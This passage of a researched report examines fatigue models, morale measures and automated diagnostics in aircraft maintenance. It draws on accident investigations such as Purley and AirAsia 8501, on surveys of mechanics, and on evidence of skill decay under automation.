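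The study has two further limitations for maintenance, where the mechanics who most need a fatigue model work at night. It left out accidents caused by maintenance workers, because the crew's fatigue could not explain them. It also analysed regular night workers separately, and there were only 161 of them. Crew errors caused 36% of their accidents, compared with 27% for everyone else, so night work appeared to carry extra risk. But among these night workers, the link between lower scores and higher risk was not statistically significant.

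*Measurement and Estimation of Sleep in Railroad Worker Employees* compared AutoSleep's sleep estimates with two-week logs from four groups of workers. The estimates were fairly good on average. Agreement ranged from 92% for signalmen, who install and repair signals, to 79% for night dispatchers. The program overestimated how much the night dispatchers slept, which makes them look more alert than they are.

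The Federal Railroad Administration later added a similar comparison to its test for accepting a model. A developer must show that the model responds to known effects of sleep loss and the body clock, and that its scores are related to the risk of human-factors accidents.

### What the roster leaves out

Just before 00:30 on 6 November 2018, a passenger train struck and killed a track worker near Purley, south of London. He had just placed warning boards and small explosive charges on the rails to mark the end of a section closed for maintenance, and had then walked beyond it with his back to the traffic. The driver sounded the horn twice, and each time the worker raised an arm without turning round, probably because he thought the train was on another line.

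*Track worker struck by a train at Stoats Nest Junction, near Purley* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), concluded that the worker was probably fatigued. He had come home from the previous night shift at about 05:30, was awake again before 09:00 and spent the day helping a friend to decorate. He had slept for about three and a half hours in the previous 24.

His labour supplier, Vital Human Resources, ran all shift patterns through a fatigue calculator that also accounted for travel time. RAIB does not report his score or what kind of formula the calculator used. He had spent his rest period painting, which the roster could not have shown.

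The worker's brother was supposed to be assisting him that night. The brother had driven a parcel delivery van all day and said he was too tired to come, but the worker signed him in anyway. In the last ten days of October, the brother had worked 102 hours for his two employers. For that total, RAIB counted only half of his scheduled hours with Vital because he had chances to rest on those shifts. His case is an example of what worried the Hong Kong lawmaker, who had no figures on agency workers with day jobs.

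Fatigue scores usually omit second jobs and other facts that affect how tired a person is. People differ in how much sleep they need and how easily they adapt to nights, and illness, medicines or a new baby can disrupt a rest period that looks adequate on the roster. The calculation may include commuting only as an average for the depot. ORR, Britain's Office of Rail and Road, says that high temperatures and the heavy physical work of track maintenance can increase fatigue. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2025), warns that models may be better at detecting fatigue from lost sleep than from workload and long duties.

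A fatigue score also leaves out the task. Two mechanics may have the same score while one replaces a reading light and the other connects a flight control. The second job is harder and an error could destroy the aircraft, so it should get the more alert person or an extra inspection. A supervisor can make that decision using facts the score does not include. A planner could also label each job by difficulty and consequence so that the scheduler keeps the riskiest jobs away from 04:00, but the labels, like the penalty for a sixth night, would be the planner's choice.

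### Why a score below the threshold is not proof of safety

A lower number on the HSE index means less fatigue, but it is a mistake to choose a threshold and treat every shift below it as safe. *Fatigue* (Basacik, 2018), a presentation for the British rail safety body RSSB, gives an example from a real incident, in which the investigators wrote that, according to the index, the driver "should not have been suffering from any fatigue issues".

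A fatigue index of 20 means that about 20 people in every 100 on that shift would probably struggle to stay awake. Even an index of 10 leaves one person in ten very tired. On a shift of ten mechanics, if each one's chance were independent, the probability of at least one being very tired would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The most widely used British thresholds are "indicative" values that a government laboratory produced in 2008. ORR's *Benefits and limitations of fatigue risk assessment tools* explains that the laboratory based them on what the great majority of the rail companies it surveyed could already achieve. They did not begin as safety limits, so a roster below them was normal for the industry at the time but not necessarily safe.

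In June 2021 HSE took the index off its website because the spreadsheet software was out of date and some users had misused the index to justify work patterns that clearly needed more action on fatigue. People who still had a copy could keep using it if they understood its limits. An earlier RSSB review, *Fatigue and its contribution to railway incidents* (2015), had found companies relying too much on the scores to decide whether someone was fit for duty. Some also averaged the score over a whole roster, which can hide one very bad night among several easy ones.

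In 2009 an air ambulance jet operated by Pel-Air ditched in the sea off Norfolk Island after the weather there deteriorated. ATSB (2017) found that Pel-Air relied too heavily on scores from a fatigue model and lacked the expertise to understand the model's assumptions. It also found that the company had too few other controls on duty, rest and standby time. These findings concerned the company's fatigue management, and the accident had other causes, including poor fuel planning and missing weather information.

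ORR neither requires nor endorses any model. It cites reviews by Drew Dawson and colleagues, Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA) and RSSB, all of which stress that a model is suitable only as one part of a wider fatigue management system. CASA also treats models as optional in its guidance, according to an IATA summary. Companies also need ways for workers to report fatigue, training for the people who write rosters, and a culture in which workers are not punished for saying they are too tired.

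ORR still sees uses for the models. They can show which shift in a roster is likely to be the worst, compare a longer break with a shorter shift, and help a manager choose who should be offered overtime. ORR warns that blind trust in a score can also restrict work that people could have done safely.

### Whether people judge fatigue any better

There are good reasons to doubt that supervisors and workers can tell who is tired, which weakens the case for letting them overrule a fatigue model. Laboratory studies have repeatedly found that people who sleep too little for many days rate themselves as only slightly sleepier while their reactions continue to slow. A supervisor who talks to a mechanic at the start of a shift at 22:00 also has to guess how tired the mechanic will be at 04:00.

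Two British train drivers each told investigators that they had momentarily fallen asleep as they approached signals near the end of a long night shift. RAIB (2016) found that neither had reported himself unfit for duty, and treated this as one of the causes. The drivers may have misjudged their fatigue, or they may have known that they were tired and said nothing. The assistant in the Purley case judged his own condition correctly but hid it because he wanted to be paid for the shift, so better self-knowledge would not have helped.

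The best example of a model adding something useful comes from aircraft maintenance. In May 2013 the engine covers came off a British Airways Airbus A319 as it left Heathrow, after technicians had left them unlatched overnight. Travel Weekly's *Call to limit long working hours in aviation sector* quotes the investigators' finding that both technicians were on overtime and had complied with the company's working-time policy. Yet an analysis of their recorded hours showed an increased risk that fatigue would affect their performance. Aerossurance's *Maintenance Personnel Fatigue and Alertness* says the investigators used the HSE index for this analysis. The company had no method of its own for assessing fatigue from the hours people had actually worked, including overtime.

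A model would have been more informative than the rule here, because the hours were legal but tiring. It would have needed the attendance records, though, because the planned roster did not include the overtime.

American rules leave even more room for this. According to SKYbrary's *Fatigue Risk in Maintenance*, an airline must give maintenance staff 24 hours off in any seven days, or the equivalent within a calendar month. A mechanic can work well over a week without a day off if the rest days come later in the month. AASM's *FAA issues advisory on fatigue among aviation maintenance personnel* reports that, according to the FAA, these workers tend to sleep three hours less a night than experts recommend. If the recommendation is eight hours, they sleep about five, as the mechanic did in the worked example. A model that assumes eight hours of sleep in every rest period would underestimate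 such a person's fatigue.

The AAIB's *G-EUOE Safety Recommendation Document*, which follows up the A319 investigation, records that every maintenance organisation approved under the European rules has been required to have a safety management system since 2 December 2024. European regulators expect this system to include effective fatigue management.

The evidence supports using a model and a supervisor together, without letting either override the other's warning. A bad score could require the supervisor to speak to the mechanic, move a critical job or add an inspection. But a tired mechanic should not have to work just because the score is good. After the Norfolk Island accident, Pel-Air introduced a similar check for pilots on standby, who fill in a short form about their recent sleep and rest before the company assigns them an unscheduled flight. If a mechanic answered such a form honestly,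 it would show that he had been up since 10:00 because of a noisy neighbour, which the roster does not record.

### Measuring sleep instead of guessing it

Wearable devices and machine-learning software could reduce the guesswork. A wristband can estimate sleep from movement, and a program can search video of a worker's face for slow blinking. In the worked example, a wristband that correctly recorded two hours of sleep would raise the mechanic's estimated sleepiness on the fourth night from 0.79 to 0.93. It could also show that someone had spent the day awake, but not whether the reason was a second job or a sick child.

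The railroad accident study does not validate fatigue-monitoring devices, because it used work schedules and did not directly measure sleep or performance. A test of these devices in maintenance would have to compare their readings with mechanics' errors, preferably on night shifts. It would also have to show that the alerts catch fatigue that a few questions about sleep would miss, since asking questions costs much less.

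The quality of wristband data would depend on workers' willingness to take part. The assistant at Purley had a financial reason to conceal his fatigue, and would have had the same reason to leave a wristband at home. A company that sends tired people home without pay will probably get worse wristband data, just as it gets fewer honest answers when it asks about fatigue.

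## Morale: what surveys of mechanics show and what software can record

Fatigue models start from the hours a person works and sleeps. Morale can't be counted this way, so researchers usually measure it by asking people how they feel about their job. Gerard Fogarty, a psychologist at the University of Southern Queensland, surveyed mechanics in the Australian armed forces about both their morale and their mistakes.

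### Morale and errors among Australian mechanics

Fogarty (2004), in *The Role of Organizational and Individual Variables in Aircraft Maintenance Performance*, analysed survey answers from 240 mechanics and trainees at the Australian Army's two main helicopter repair bases. Staff received the forms in their pay envelopes and returned them anonymously, directly to him. More than 90% replied.

Morale covered job satisfaction, with statements such as "I like maintenance work", and commitment, with statements such as "I am proud to tell others that I am part of this unit". The mechanics also rated their stress, psychological health and sleep, and the safety climate, meaning how they saw the unit's safety policies, procedures and rewards. They reported errors in the same way, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "I make errors in my job from time to time".

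Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in errors that goes with each rating:

| What the mechanics rated | Correlation with reported errors | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.48 | 23% |
| Poor psychological health | 0.31 | 10% |
| Training | −0.19 | 4% |
| Recognition for good work | −0.16 | 3% |
| Commitment to the unit | −0.10 | 1% |
| Job satisfaction | −0.07 | 0.5% |
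| Fatigue | −0.05 | 0.3% |

Mechanics with high morale reported almost as many errors as those with low morale, and neither morale correlation is statistically significant. The error score came from only three questions whose answers did not agree closely, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is, but the usual correction would move the two morale figures only to about −0.14 and −0.10. The last row is a better reason for caution, because it shows no link between fatigue and errors. Other evidence does link them, so the questionnaire could also have missed an effect of morale.

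Fogarty then fitted a statistical model that estimates several links at once. A good safety climate was associated with much better morale, and psychological strain was the main predictor of errors. Morale had a positive coefficient of 0.28 in predicting errors, which taken literally means that happier mechanics make more mistakes. Fogarty attributed this to overlap between the measures, because the sign turned negative when he removed the link from strain to errors. A scheduling program that used the 0.28 coefficient would count good morale as increasing the risk of error.

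Morale was more clearly linked to plans to leave. Job satisfaction had a correlation of −0.30 with wanting to quit maintenance, and commitment had one of −0.33. Each resignation leaves a shift with fewer people until the company finds a replacement, so low morale could make the work less safe even if it does not make mechanics less careful. Fogarty could not test this because he surveyed everyone only once.

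Fogarty and Worth summarise three surveys of 448, 106 and 307 people in *Modelling Errors and Violations in High-Risk Industries*. The first probably includes the 240 mechanics above, since the mix of trainees and tradespeople matches. In the second, which covered mostly recent recruits, the link between morale and errors was again not significant, but fatigue was associated with errors (0.25).

The third survey also covered deliberate departures from procedure. In interviews, mechanics said that shortages and work pressure often forced them to take shortcuts, and that they relied on their own skill to keep the result safe. But mechanics who reported more of these departures also reported more errors.

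Results from civilian workplaces are less clear. Uhuegho (2017) surveyed 134 volunteers at American maintenance companies to test the model in Fogarty's *Psychological strain mediates the impact of safety climate on maintenance errors* (2005). The data did not fit the model, and after several revisions none of its links was significant. In simpler analyses, however, safety climate, strain and errors were related.

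All these surveys depend on what people say about themselves. Someone in a low mood may give gloomy answers to every question, including the ones about mistakes. Fogarty measured mood separately and found that it explained 6% of the variation in errors, so it accounts for only part of the pattern. Some stress statements also come close to asking about errors, such as "Workload pressures have at times affected the quality of my work" in the 448-person survey. Errors could also cause stress, since a mechanic who has just made a serious mistake is likely to feel stressed.

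### Control over one's own work

A scheduling program may affect morale by taking away choices about when and how to work. In *Designing a Safer Workplace*, Parker, Axtell and Turner (2001) surveyed 161 machine operators, technicians and other production staff at a glass company in the north of England, then surveyed them again 18 months later. Their measure of job autonomy covered workers' control over when and how they did their tasks.

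At the second survey, workers with more autonomy reported working more safely, even after the researchers allowed for everyone's earlier answers (standardised coefficient 0.21, where 0 means no link). But autonomy at the first survey did not predict safe working 18 months later, so the study cannot show that autonomy came first. A supportive supervisor did predict it (0.19), though this result was borderline when the researchers analysed supervision on its own.

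The link with autonomy seemed to depend on commitment to the company. When Parker and colleagues added commitment to the analysis, the coefficient for autonomy fell to 0.14 and was no longer significant. Commitment is also one half of Fogarty's morale measure, which had almost no connection with errors. The two studies' results may differ because Parker and colleagues asked whether people wore protective equipment and kept to the safety rules, while Fogarty asked about errors. Loyalty to the company may make a worker more willing to put on goggles without making them any better at remembering a step in a test sequence.

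Their safety measure was also weak. It used three questions, and its correlation with team leaders' ratings of the same people was only 0.22. Anyone who admitted bending a rule "when I know it's safe to do so" scored as less safe, even if bending it was the right decision.

Official injury records show a similar pattern. In Safety+Health's *On Research*, a researcher describes a study that compared companies' personnel practices with injury rates held by Britain's HSE. Of these practices, giving employees control over when and how they worked seemed most related to safety. However, the rates count injuries to workers, so they miss maintenance errors that don't hurt the mechanic, such as fitting the wrong bolt.

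Mechanics also have less freedom to choose their methods than many factory workers, because they must follow the maintenance manual. They have more say over the order of jobs, how they search for a fault and whom they work with. A scheduler or a diagnostic tool can take over these decisions.

### Surveys of software that manages people

Research on how workers experience such software has grown quickly, but little of it concerns maintenance. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 middle managers about algorithmic management, meaning software that does or supports part of a manager's job. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* reports that 90% of American managers said their company used at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries surveyed and 40% in Japan.

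The definition is broad. It covers 15 uses, from allocating work schedules to monitoring fatigue, and includes programs that only record working time. Among managers, 60% thought the tools improved their own decisions, while 27% thought workers' physical and mental health was inadequately protected. These are managers' impressions, so they are weak evidence of workers' morale.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) surveyed 70,316 workers across the European Union in 2024 and 2025, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), a JRC paper based on this survey, found that some forms of digital monitoring and algorithmic management were associated with less autonomy and more intense work. Almost all of these cases were in Central and Eastern Europe, while job quality in Western countries was generally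 neither better nor worse. The paper attributes the contrast to labour market institutions, a term that usually covers unions and employment law.

FEPS, a political foundation, describes a less favourable result from Norway. A survey there by Hilde Nagell linked algorithmic management to lower trust, job satisfaction and motivation, and to higher stress. FEPS adds that these effects are not inevitable and depend heavily on workplace conditions.

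Hangars and depots are only partly like the workplaces in these surveys. The JRC paper found that software monitored people in routine manual jobs more than those in intellectual ones, and maintenance is manual but often not routine. Manuals and safety rules controlled much of a mechanic's day long before scheduling software did. Licensed engineers also sign for the work, which gives them a reason to object to a bad plan. Warehouse workers may not have that reason. Fogarty's survey did cover mechanics, but they were soldiers working normal schedules in peacetime.

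### What a scheduler could count

A scheduler needs numerical inputs, and a company already has several figures that might serve as measures of morale. The last column of this table contains predictions based on people's incentives, not findings from studies in hangars.

| Input | What it measures | How it can mislead | Likely response if it becomes a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey score | How people say they feel | Cautious people hide a low opinion | Supervisors press staff for high scores |
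| Absence | Days away from work | A sick child looks the same as disaffection | People come to work ill |
| Overtime | Extra hours accepted | Goodwill, debt and short staffing look alike | Some hours go unrecorded |
| Shift swaps | How often people trade shifts | A friendly team may swap as often as people avoiding a bad supervisor | Mechanics swap privately |
| Share of night work | How evenly nights fall | An equal share may suit nobody | Managers refuse swaps that upset the totals |

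Private shift swaps and unrecorded hours would also make fatigue scores less reliable, because the fatigue model uses the same records. The program might give a good score to someone who was at home and no score to the person who worked the shift.

Survey scores come closest to measuring morale, but they need interpretation. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024), a paper from the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, describes a 48-question survey used across Europe. A large share of neutral answers can mean that people are unsure, that the question does not fit their work or that they prefer not to say. Eurocontrol recommends confidential workshops to find out the reasons for the scores. A scheduler that imported only the average would skip this step. Pilbeam (2022), in *How should we assess safety climate in aviation maintenance?*, warns that safety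 climate assessments normally ignore the wider context, which can make them misleading.

Small teams add a statistical problem. Job satisfaction in Fogarty's survey averaged 3.38 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.59. If someone formed shifts of ten by picking those mechanics at random, about 95% of the shift averages would fall within this distance of 3.38:

1.96 × 0.59 / √10 = 0.37

One shift could therefore score 3.1 and another 3.6 even if the company treated them the same. A program that rearranged work because of that gap would often be responding to random variation.

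The share of night work is easier to calculate. Suppose three mechanics cover six nights over two weeks, and two of those nights are Saturdays. If each works two nights, the count is 2, 2 and 2, even if one of them works both Saturdays. A planner who thinks this unfair could count each Saturday as two nights. The totals would then be 4, 2 and 2, and the program would tend to give the Saturdays to different people, for totals of 3, 3 and 2. But the mechanic with both Saturdays may have asked for them because he looks after his children during the week.

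Suppose the mechanics start with two nights each, and one gives a night to a colleague who wants the extra pay. The plain count becomes 3, 2 and 1, so the program would record a less fair roster, although both mechanics prefer it.

A planner could still give morale a penalty score, like the one for the sixth night in the Hong Kong example. But Fogarty's near-zero correlations between morale and errors give no basis for deciding how many points of job satisfaction justify postponing a repair.

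### Published rules and a supervisor's discretion

A supervisor's discretion can also damage morale. Supervisors may give the easier shifts to friends, or assume that people without children do not mind working at Christmas. If the company publishes its rules for assigning night shifts, mechanics can check whether they have been given more than their share. They can also challenge the rules, which is easier than challenging a supervisor's private reasons.

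Some of the survey evidence supports openness. In the glass company, good communication was more strongly linked to safe working (0.30) than autonomy was, and one of the questions about communication was whether managers explained the reasons for changes. The OECD suggests that software could make managers' decisions more consistent and objective, which might benefit workers. American managers commonly said the software reduced bias, but managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to report no effect or an increase.

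Self-rostering gives mechanics more control by letting them choose or bid for shifts, while a program checks that every shift has enough people with the right skills. The program does not have to estimate how anyone feels, because the mechanics state their own preferences. It would still need hard limits on hours, since someone short of money may bid for too many nights. Supervisors would also need the power to make exceptions, for example for a mechanic whose father is dying and who does not want to explain this on a form.

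The case for published rules and self-rostering is indirect, because none of these studies compared either one with a supervisor's discretion. Nor did any of them measure mechanics' morale before and after a decision tool was introduced. Eurocontrol's paper considers how AI might change safety culture, but relies on the judgement of three experts. JRC's *Data from the AIM-WORK survey* (2025) acknowledges there is still little evidence on how algorithmic management changes working conditions.

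A maintenance company could collect such evidence fairly cheaply by giving mechanics at one depot the same questionnaire before and after the depot starts using a scheduler, and comparing their answers with those from a depot that does not have it yet. The company would have to record software faults separately, because extra work caused by a faulty program, as on the F-35 fighter, could lower morale even if the schedules were good. Fogarty's *Maintenance Environment Survey (MES) (2nd version)* contains a suitable question, on whether other workgroups appreciate the problems they cause by amending their work schedules. The answers might improve if the scheduler fits late jobs around approved ones, but would probably get worse if it rearranges everyone's work for the night for a small gain in efficiency.

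## AirAsia Flight 8501 and the loss of troubleshooting skill

Schedulers and fatigue models affect when mechanics work and on which jobs, while built-in tests affect the repair itself, because a mechanic looking for a fault on a modern airliner usually starts from a message the aircraft has produced. These tests use fixed rules, not machine learning.

On 28 December 2014, Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501, an Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore, stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 162 people aboard. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, traces a fault that the aircraft had reported for weeks and that mechanics had repeatedly signed off as fixed.

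### A fault that kept coming back

A large rudder movement at high speed could overload the aircraft's structure, so the A320 has a limiter that restricts how far the rudder can move. Two computers control it, with the second on standby. When both of the limiter's channels failed, the pilots heard a chime and saw an amber message with an instruction to switch each computer off and on again. Resetting the computers this way usually cleared the fault.

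After landing, the aircraft produces a post-flight report that lists the warnings from the flight, the component that has apparently failed and the matching chapter of Airbus's troubleshooting manual. Mechanics at Indonesia AirAsia checked the pilots' written complaints against this report and then followed the chapter. The aircraft therefore supplied both the first guess at the cause and the procedure for testing it.

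The airline's records and the flight recorder give different pictures of how often the limiter failed:

| Record | Period | Limiter faults |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' entries in the technical log | November and December 2014 | 14 reports |
| Post-flight reports | 27 November to 27 December | 11 occurrences |
| Maintenance database | 2014 | 23 occurrences |
| Flight data recorder | The 73 flights before the accident | Faults on 13 flights |

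On 19 December alone, the limiter failed 22 times in two flights. The pilots cleared every failure with the reset, and the defect reporting system logged all 22 as one event. The flight recorder shows faults on eight flights on 20, 22 and 23 December, yet the technical log has no pilot report about the limiter for those dates. Pilots may see little reason to report a message they have just cleared, but without those reports the mechanics had fewer signs that the fault was getting worse.

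### Why each repair counted as complete

Switching a computer off and on is a legitimate repair for some faults. According to the pilots' handbook, a brief electrical disturbance can make a computer behave abnormally, and interrupting its power can stop this. Mechanics reset the two computers with the cockpit buttons or by pulling their circuit breakers, then tested the automatic flight system. If it passed, they closed the job. KNKT found that they had followed the troubleshooting manual.

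On 19 December, mechanics entered the recurring fault in the log of deferred defects, which are known faults that may wait for repair. A test after the day's flights found nothing, and they closed the entry the same day. The airline's reliability report for November had already listed four pilot reports of the fault on this aircraft. It mentioned the same test and said, "No further action required."

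On 25 December, the message appeared as the aircraft left the gate at Surabaya, so the captain returned. A mechanic reset the circuit breakers and the built-in test passed, but the message came back as soon as the crew started an engine. This time the manual required the mechanic to replace the second computer. Surabaya had no spare, so the mechanic took one from an aircraft in maintenance. The A320 then flew to Kuala Lumpur and back without trouble. A workshop later examined the original computer, could not confirm any fault and returned it to service.

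The aircraft crashed on the morning of 28 December. The day before, the message had appeared briefly while the aircraft was taxiing in. The post-flight report did not mention it, although the flight recorder shows that one channel had already failed during the descent. Mechanics reset both computers, and the system passed its test again.

Investigators recovered the limiter from the wreckage and found cracked solder joints in the electronics of both channels. Such cracks can interrupt the circuit and disable the limiter. Solder joints like these weaken as they heat and cool with every flight and every time the power is switched on or off. Airbus had opened its first file on the problem in 1993, and this unit already included two rounds of improvements. The post-flight reports had mostly listed faults in the first computer and the limiter's actuator, yet maintenance staff replaced only the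 second computer and otherwise relied on resets and tests.

A cracked joint can make contact again, so the system may pass a test while the crack is still there. Suppose that a cracked limiter passes nine tests out of ten, a sound one always passes, and the mechanic thinks a crack is as likely as not. After one pass, the probability of a crack is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

The nine-in-ten figure is invented, but it shows how little a single passed test proves about an intermittent fault. The fault kept returning, which was much stronger evidence, and a mechanic could see this only by looking across jobs that colleagues had already closed.

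### The crew's part in the crash

The limiter failed four times within 15 minutes on the last flight. The pilots followed the instruction on the screen after each of the first three. The flight recorder data after the fourth failure match those from 25 December, when the mechanic reset the circuit breakers on the ground. The computers lost power, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling and steep banking. The aircraft rolled 54 degrees to the left. The co-pilot pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed steeply and stalled, and the pilots did not regain control. Neither pilot had practised recovering from such an upset in an A320 simulator. The limiter had failed on many earlier flights without an accident, so the fault alone did not cause the crash.

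The captain had also been in command on 25 December. He had asked the mechanic whether he could do the same reset himself if the problem returned, and the mechanic had said he could whenever the screen instructed him to. The on-screen instructions called only for using the buttons. The handbook warned pilots not to reset more than one computer at a time unless instructed, and not to touch a circuit breaker in flight unless they fully understood the consequences. The captain may have learned a reset on the ground that was dangerous to perform in flight.

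### Whether the tool or the procedures displaced judgement

The aircraft's monitoring repeatedly alerted the mechanics to the fault, but they wrongly treated a passed test as proof that it had gone. This resembles automation bias, but the procedure also led them to make the mistake. A mechanic who wanted to investigate further would have had to justify holding back an aircraft that had just passed the test in the manual.

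The airline did have rules for faults that kept returning. One of its manuals classed a defect as repetitive once pilots had reported it more than once in seven flights. Each shift then had to put a licensed engineer in charge of it, and the defect stayed open until seven days had passed without a recurrence. If the usual repairs failed, staff had to seek help from the manufacturer. But the wording in another manual could be read as also requiring three failed attempts at repair. If a reset followed by a passed test counts as a successful repair, the defect never reaches three failures. KNKT lists the airline's analysis of its maintenance data among the accident's contributing factors.

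Malaysia AirAsia, a sister company, told investigators that it handled faults differently. Its aircraft sent fault reports to the ground automatically, whereas Indonesia AirAsia collected them by hand. A team of specialists examined recurring faults. Staff normally followed the troubleshooting manual, but they could depart from its sequence of steps to avoid repeating the same checks, and could ask the manufacturer for help.

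Procedures and record-keeping therefore explain more of this failure than any loss of skill does. The maintenance records cannot show whether the mechanics would have found the cracked solder without the aircraft's messages, and each mechanic may have seen the fault only once or twice. The attitude behind the procedures was probably common. The Jakarta Post (2015), reporting on the findings, quoted a man who called repeated trouble normal and acceptable as long as staff fixed it according to the manual.

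### Mechanics on the Boeing 787 and the NH90

*Next Generation Aircraft and the possible risks for Maintenance* (2017), a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), examined how automation had affected the work of maintenance staff. It drew on workshops with 43 instructors and interviews with 12 licensed mechanics who had moved from older aircraft to heavily automated ones. Six of the mechanics worked for the Dutch armed forces and had moved from the Lynx helicopter to the NH90. The other six worked for KLM and had moved mainly from the Boeing 737 to the 787.

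The mechanics generally trusted the automation and felt that it supported them well. On the older aircraft they had often removed and replaced parts, but now they solved most problems with computer tests and resets in the cockpit. The old systems gave them measurements, while the new ones often gave a result or recommended a repair. Mechanics could not always see which data the system had used, or how the recommended repair related to the original problem. They considered the new aircraft more complex, but once they were used to it, they found the thinking no harder than before, and sometimes easier.

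They also described having less room for interpretation. They had to follow the system's advice step by step and felt they should never think they knew better than the system. If the manuals did not lead to a solution, they were supposed to consult experts, but they often tried to reason the problem out first because calling in the engineering department could delay the aircraft. They discussed faults with colleagues, and some shared photographs in a group chat.

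One of their examples shows why this reasoning still mattered. If a procedure includes a step to switch on the hydraulics and they are already on, the test fails even though nothing is wrong with the aircraft. The mechanic then has to work out whether the order of the steps matters for safety or only for the program. The mechanics also said that the system sometimes had no correct answer when several things went wrong at once, because nobody had programmed that combination.

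The instructors were more worried, and said that mechanics were losing their troubleshooting skills, becoming lazy and never gaining hands-on experience. However, the workshops began with a five-minute talk on the risks of automation, which may have influenced what the instructors listed.

The mechanics did not fear for their own skills, because their generation still wanted to know how things worked, but they were less sure about the next generation. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators. NLR recorded the mechanics' opinions but did not test anyone's skill, and twelve people are too few to represent the profession. Their employers had also reorganised the work when the new aircraft arrived, so the mechanics could not fully separate the effects of the two changes. NLR acknowledged that there were no validated data on failures caused by automation in maintenance.

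### Trust in AI among maintenance staff

The mechanics in the Dutch study were talking about diagnostic systems they used at work, which NLR describes as rule-based. Attitudes to AI in general are less favourable. *Trust in AI in Commercial Aviation Maintenance* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2026) reports 102 complete responses to an online survey, collected between June 2025 and February 2026. About a third of respondents were maintenance technicians and another third were managers. Only 37% trusted AI to assist with maintenance tasks, 42% were neutral and 21% did not trust it.

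The survey's headline figures need care because they count "somewhat" as a positive answer. The paper reports, for example, that 72% believe AI can make accurate and timely decisions. Separating the answers gives a less confident picture:

| Question | Extremely or very | Somewhat | Not so or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that AI makes accurate and timely decisions | 21% | 52% | 28% |
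| Confidence that AI is safe and reliable | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Importance of understanding how AI decides | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Importance of being able to override AI and stay informed | 89% | 7% | 4% |

Respondents strongly wanted to be able to override AI, however the answers are counted. Asked whether they would trust an AI agent to decide without them, 29% said they would, 36% said they would not and 34% were neutral. Miller and colleagues conclude that 70% do not trust AI to make decisions, but that figure counts the neutral answers as distrust.

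A mechanic may want the power to override a tool and still seldom use it. The NH90 and 787 mechanics felt discouraged from thinking they knew better. The survey does not show how often respondents had gone against a tool's advice, or whether they could have found the fault themselves.

### Skill decay in pilots and doctors

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research on airline pilots by Casner and colleagues (2014). Pilots who relied on automation largely kept their manual control skills but did worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. Troubleshooting is more like the skills that weakened, so a mechanic could remain quick and neat with tools while becoming worse at finding faults.

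Experience may not prevent this. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots who flew a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance more strongly than total flying experience did. The study tested handling rather than diagnosis, but it is a reason not to assume that a mechanic with 20 years of experience can still do a job they last did five years ago.

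The most discussed recent evidence comes from medicine and involves a tool that does use machine learning. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After their centres introduced software that helps spot adenomas, the detection rate in examinations without the software fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative fall of about a fifth.

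Margondai and colleagues summarise several objections from critics. The patients before and after the change differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor will find. The study included only 19 doctors and did not report how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search most carefully. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. An earlier randomised trial had found that this type of software did not improve detection.

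Even if the fall was real, the doctors may have looked less carefully without losing the ability to see adenomas, and more training would not necessarily fix that. Research on calculators also gives some reason to doubt that using a tool erodes skill. Reviews covering well over a hundred classroom studies found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. The evidence makes skill decay in maintenance plausible, especially in diagnosis, but gives no basis for estimating its size.

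### What a study of mechanics would have to measure

The two-depot comparison suggested for morale could also measure skill if mechanics took repeated tests without the tool instead of answering a questionnaire. Gan and Gan recommend planting known errors in otherwise sound cases that participants have never seen. In maintenance, these errors could be simulated faults on a training rig. Some faults should be intermittent, like the cracked solder, because a mechanic who can find a dead component may still miss one that works most of the time.

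The researchers would also have to count false alarms. Suppose a mechanic finds 80% of the planted faults and wrongly condemns 10% of the sound components. Two years later he still finds 80% but condemns 25%. His detection rate is unchanged, yet he has become worse at telling faulty parts from good ones. A standard index of sensitivity, d′, shows the decline:

d′ = z(faults found) − z(sound parts condemned)

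Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero.

Before: d′ = 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12

After: d′ = 0.84 − (−0.67) = 1.51

Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones would still leave a standard error of about 0.25 in their example. Few employers would let a mechanic work through 200 test cases, so a study would probably have to pool results from many mechanics. It should also record how long each diagnosis took, how many parts the mechanic would have replaced and whether he identified the cause, since troubleshooting involves more than deciding whether something is broken.

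Records of real work would show how much practice each mechanic still gets and whether faults return after repair. Technical logs are not enough to track returning faults. The A320's log contains one event for the day its limiter failed 22 times, so researchers would need data from the aircraft's own recorder.

### Practice without the tool

NLR recommends that mechanics regularly practise finding faults without the complete fault isolation manual, which gives step-by-step instructions for diagnosis. They would explain the symptoms from their knowledge of the system and choose the next test themselves, while the instructor coaches them instead of giving the answer. Refresher courses should continue this practice. Letting trainees see a tool fail can also reduce complacency, but NLR prefers realistic combinations of faults that the automation cannot resolve, because invented failures might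 do lasting damage to trust in the tool.

The exercises need not be expensive. A training device must reproduce the logic of the system, but it does not have to look like the aircraft, and mechanics can also work through a case on paper with colleagues. NLR cites research on a simulated industrial process in which mental rehearsal slowed the loss of knowledge, though real practice worked better. NLR did not test its recommendations on mechanics.

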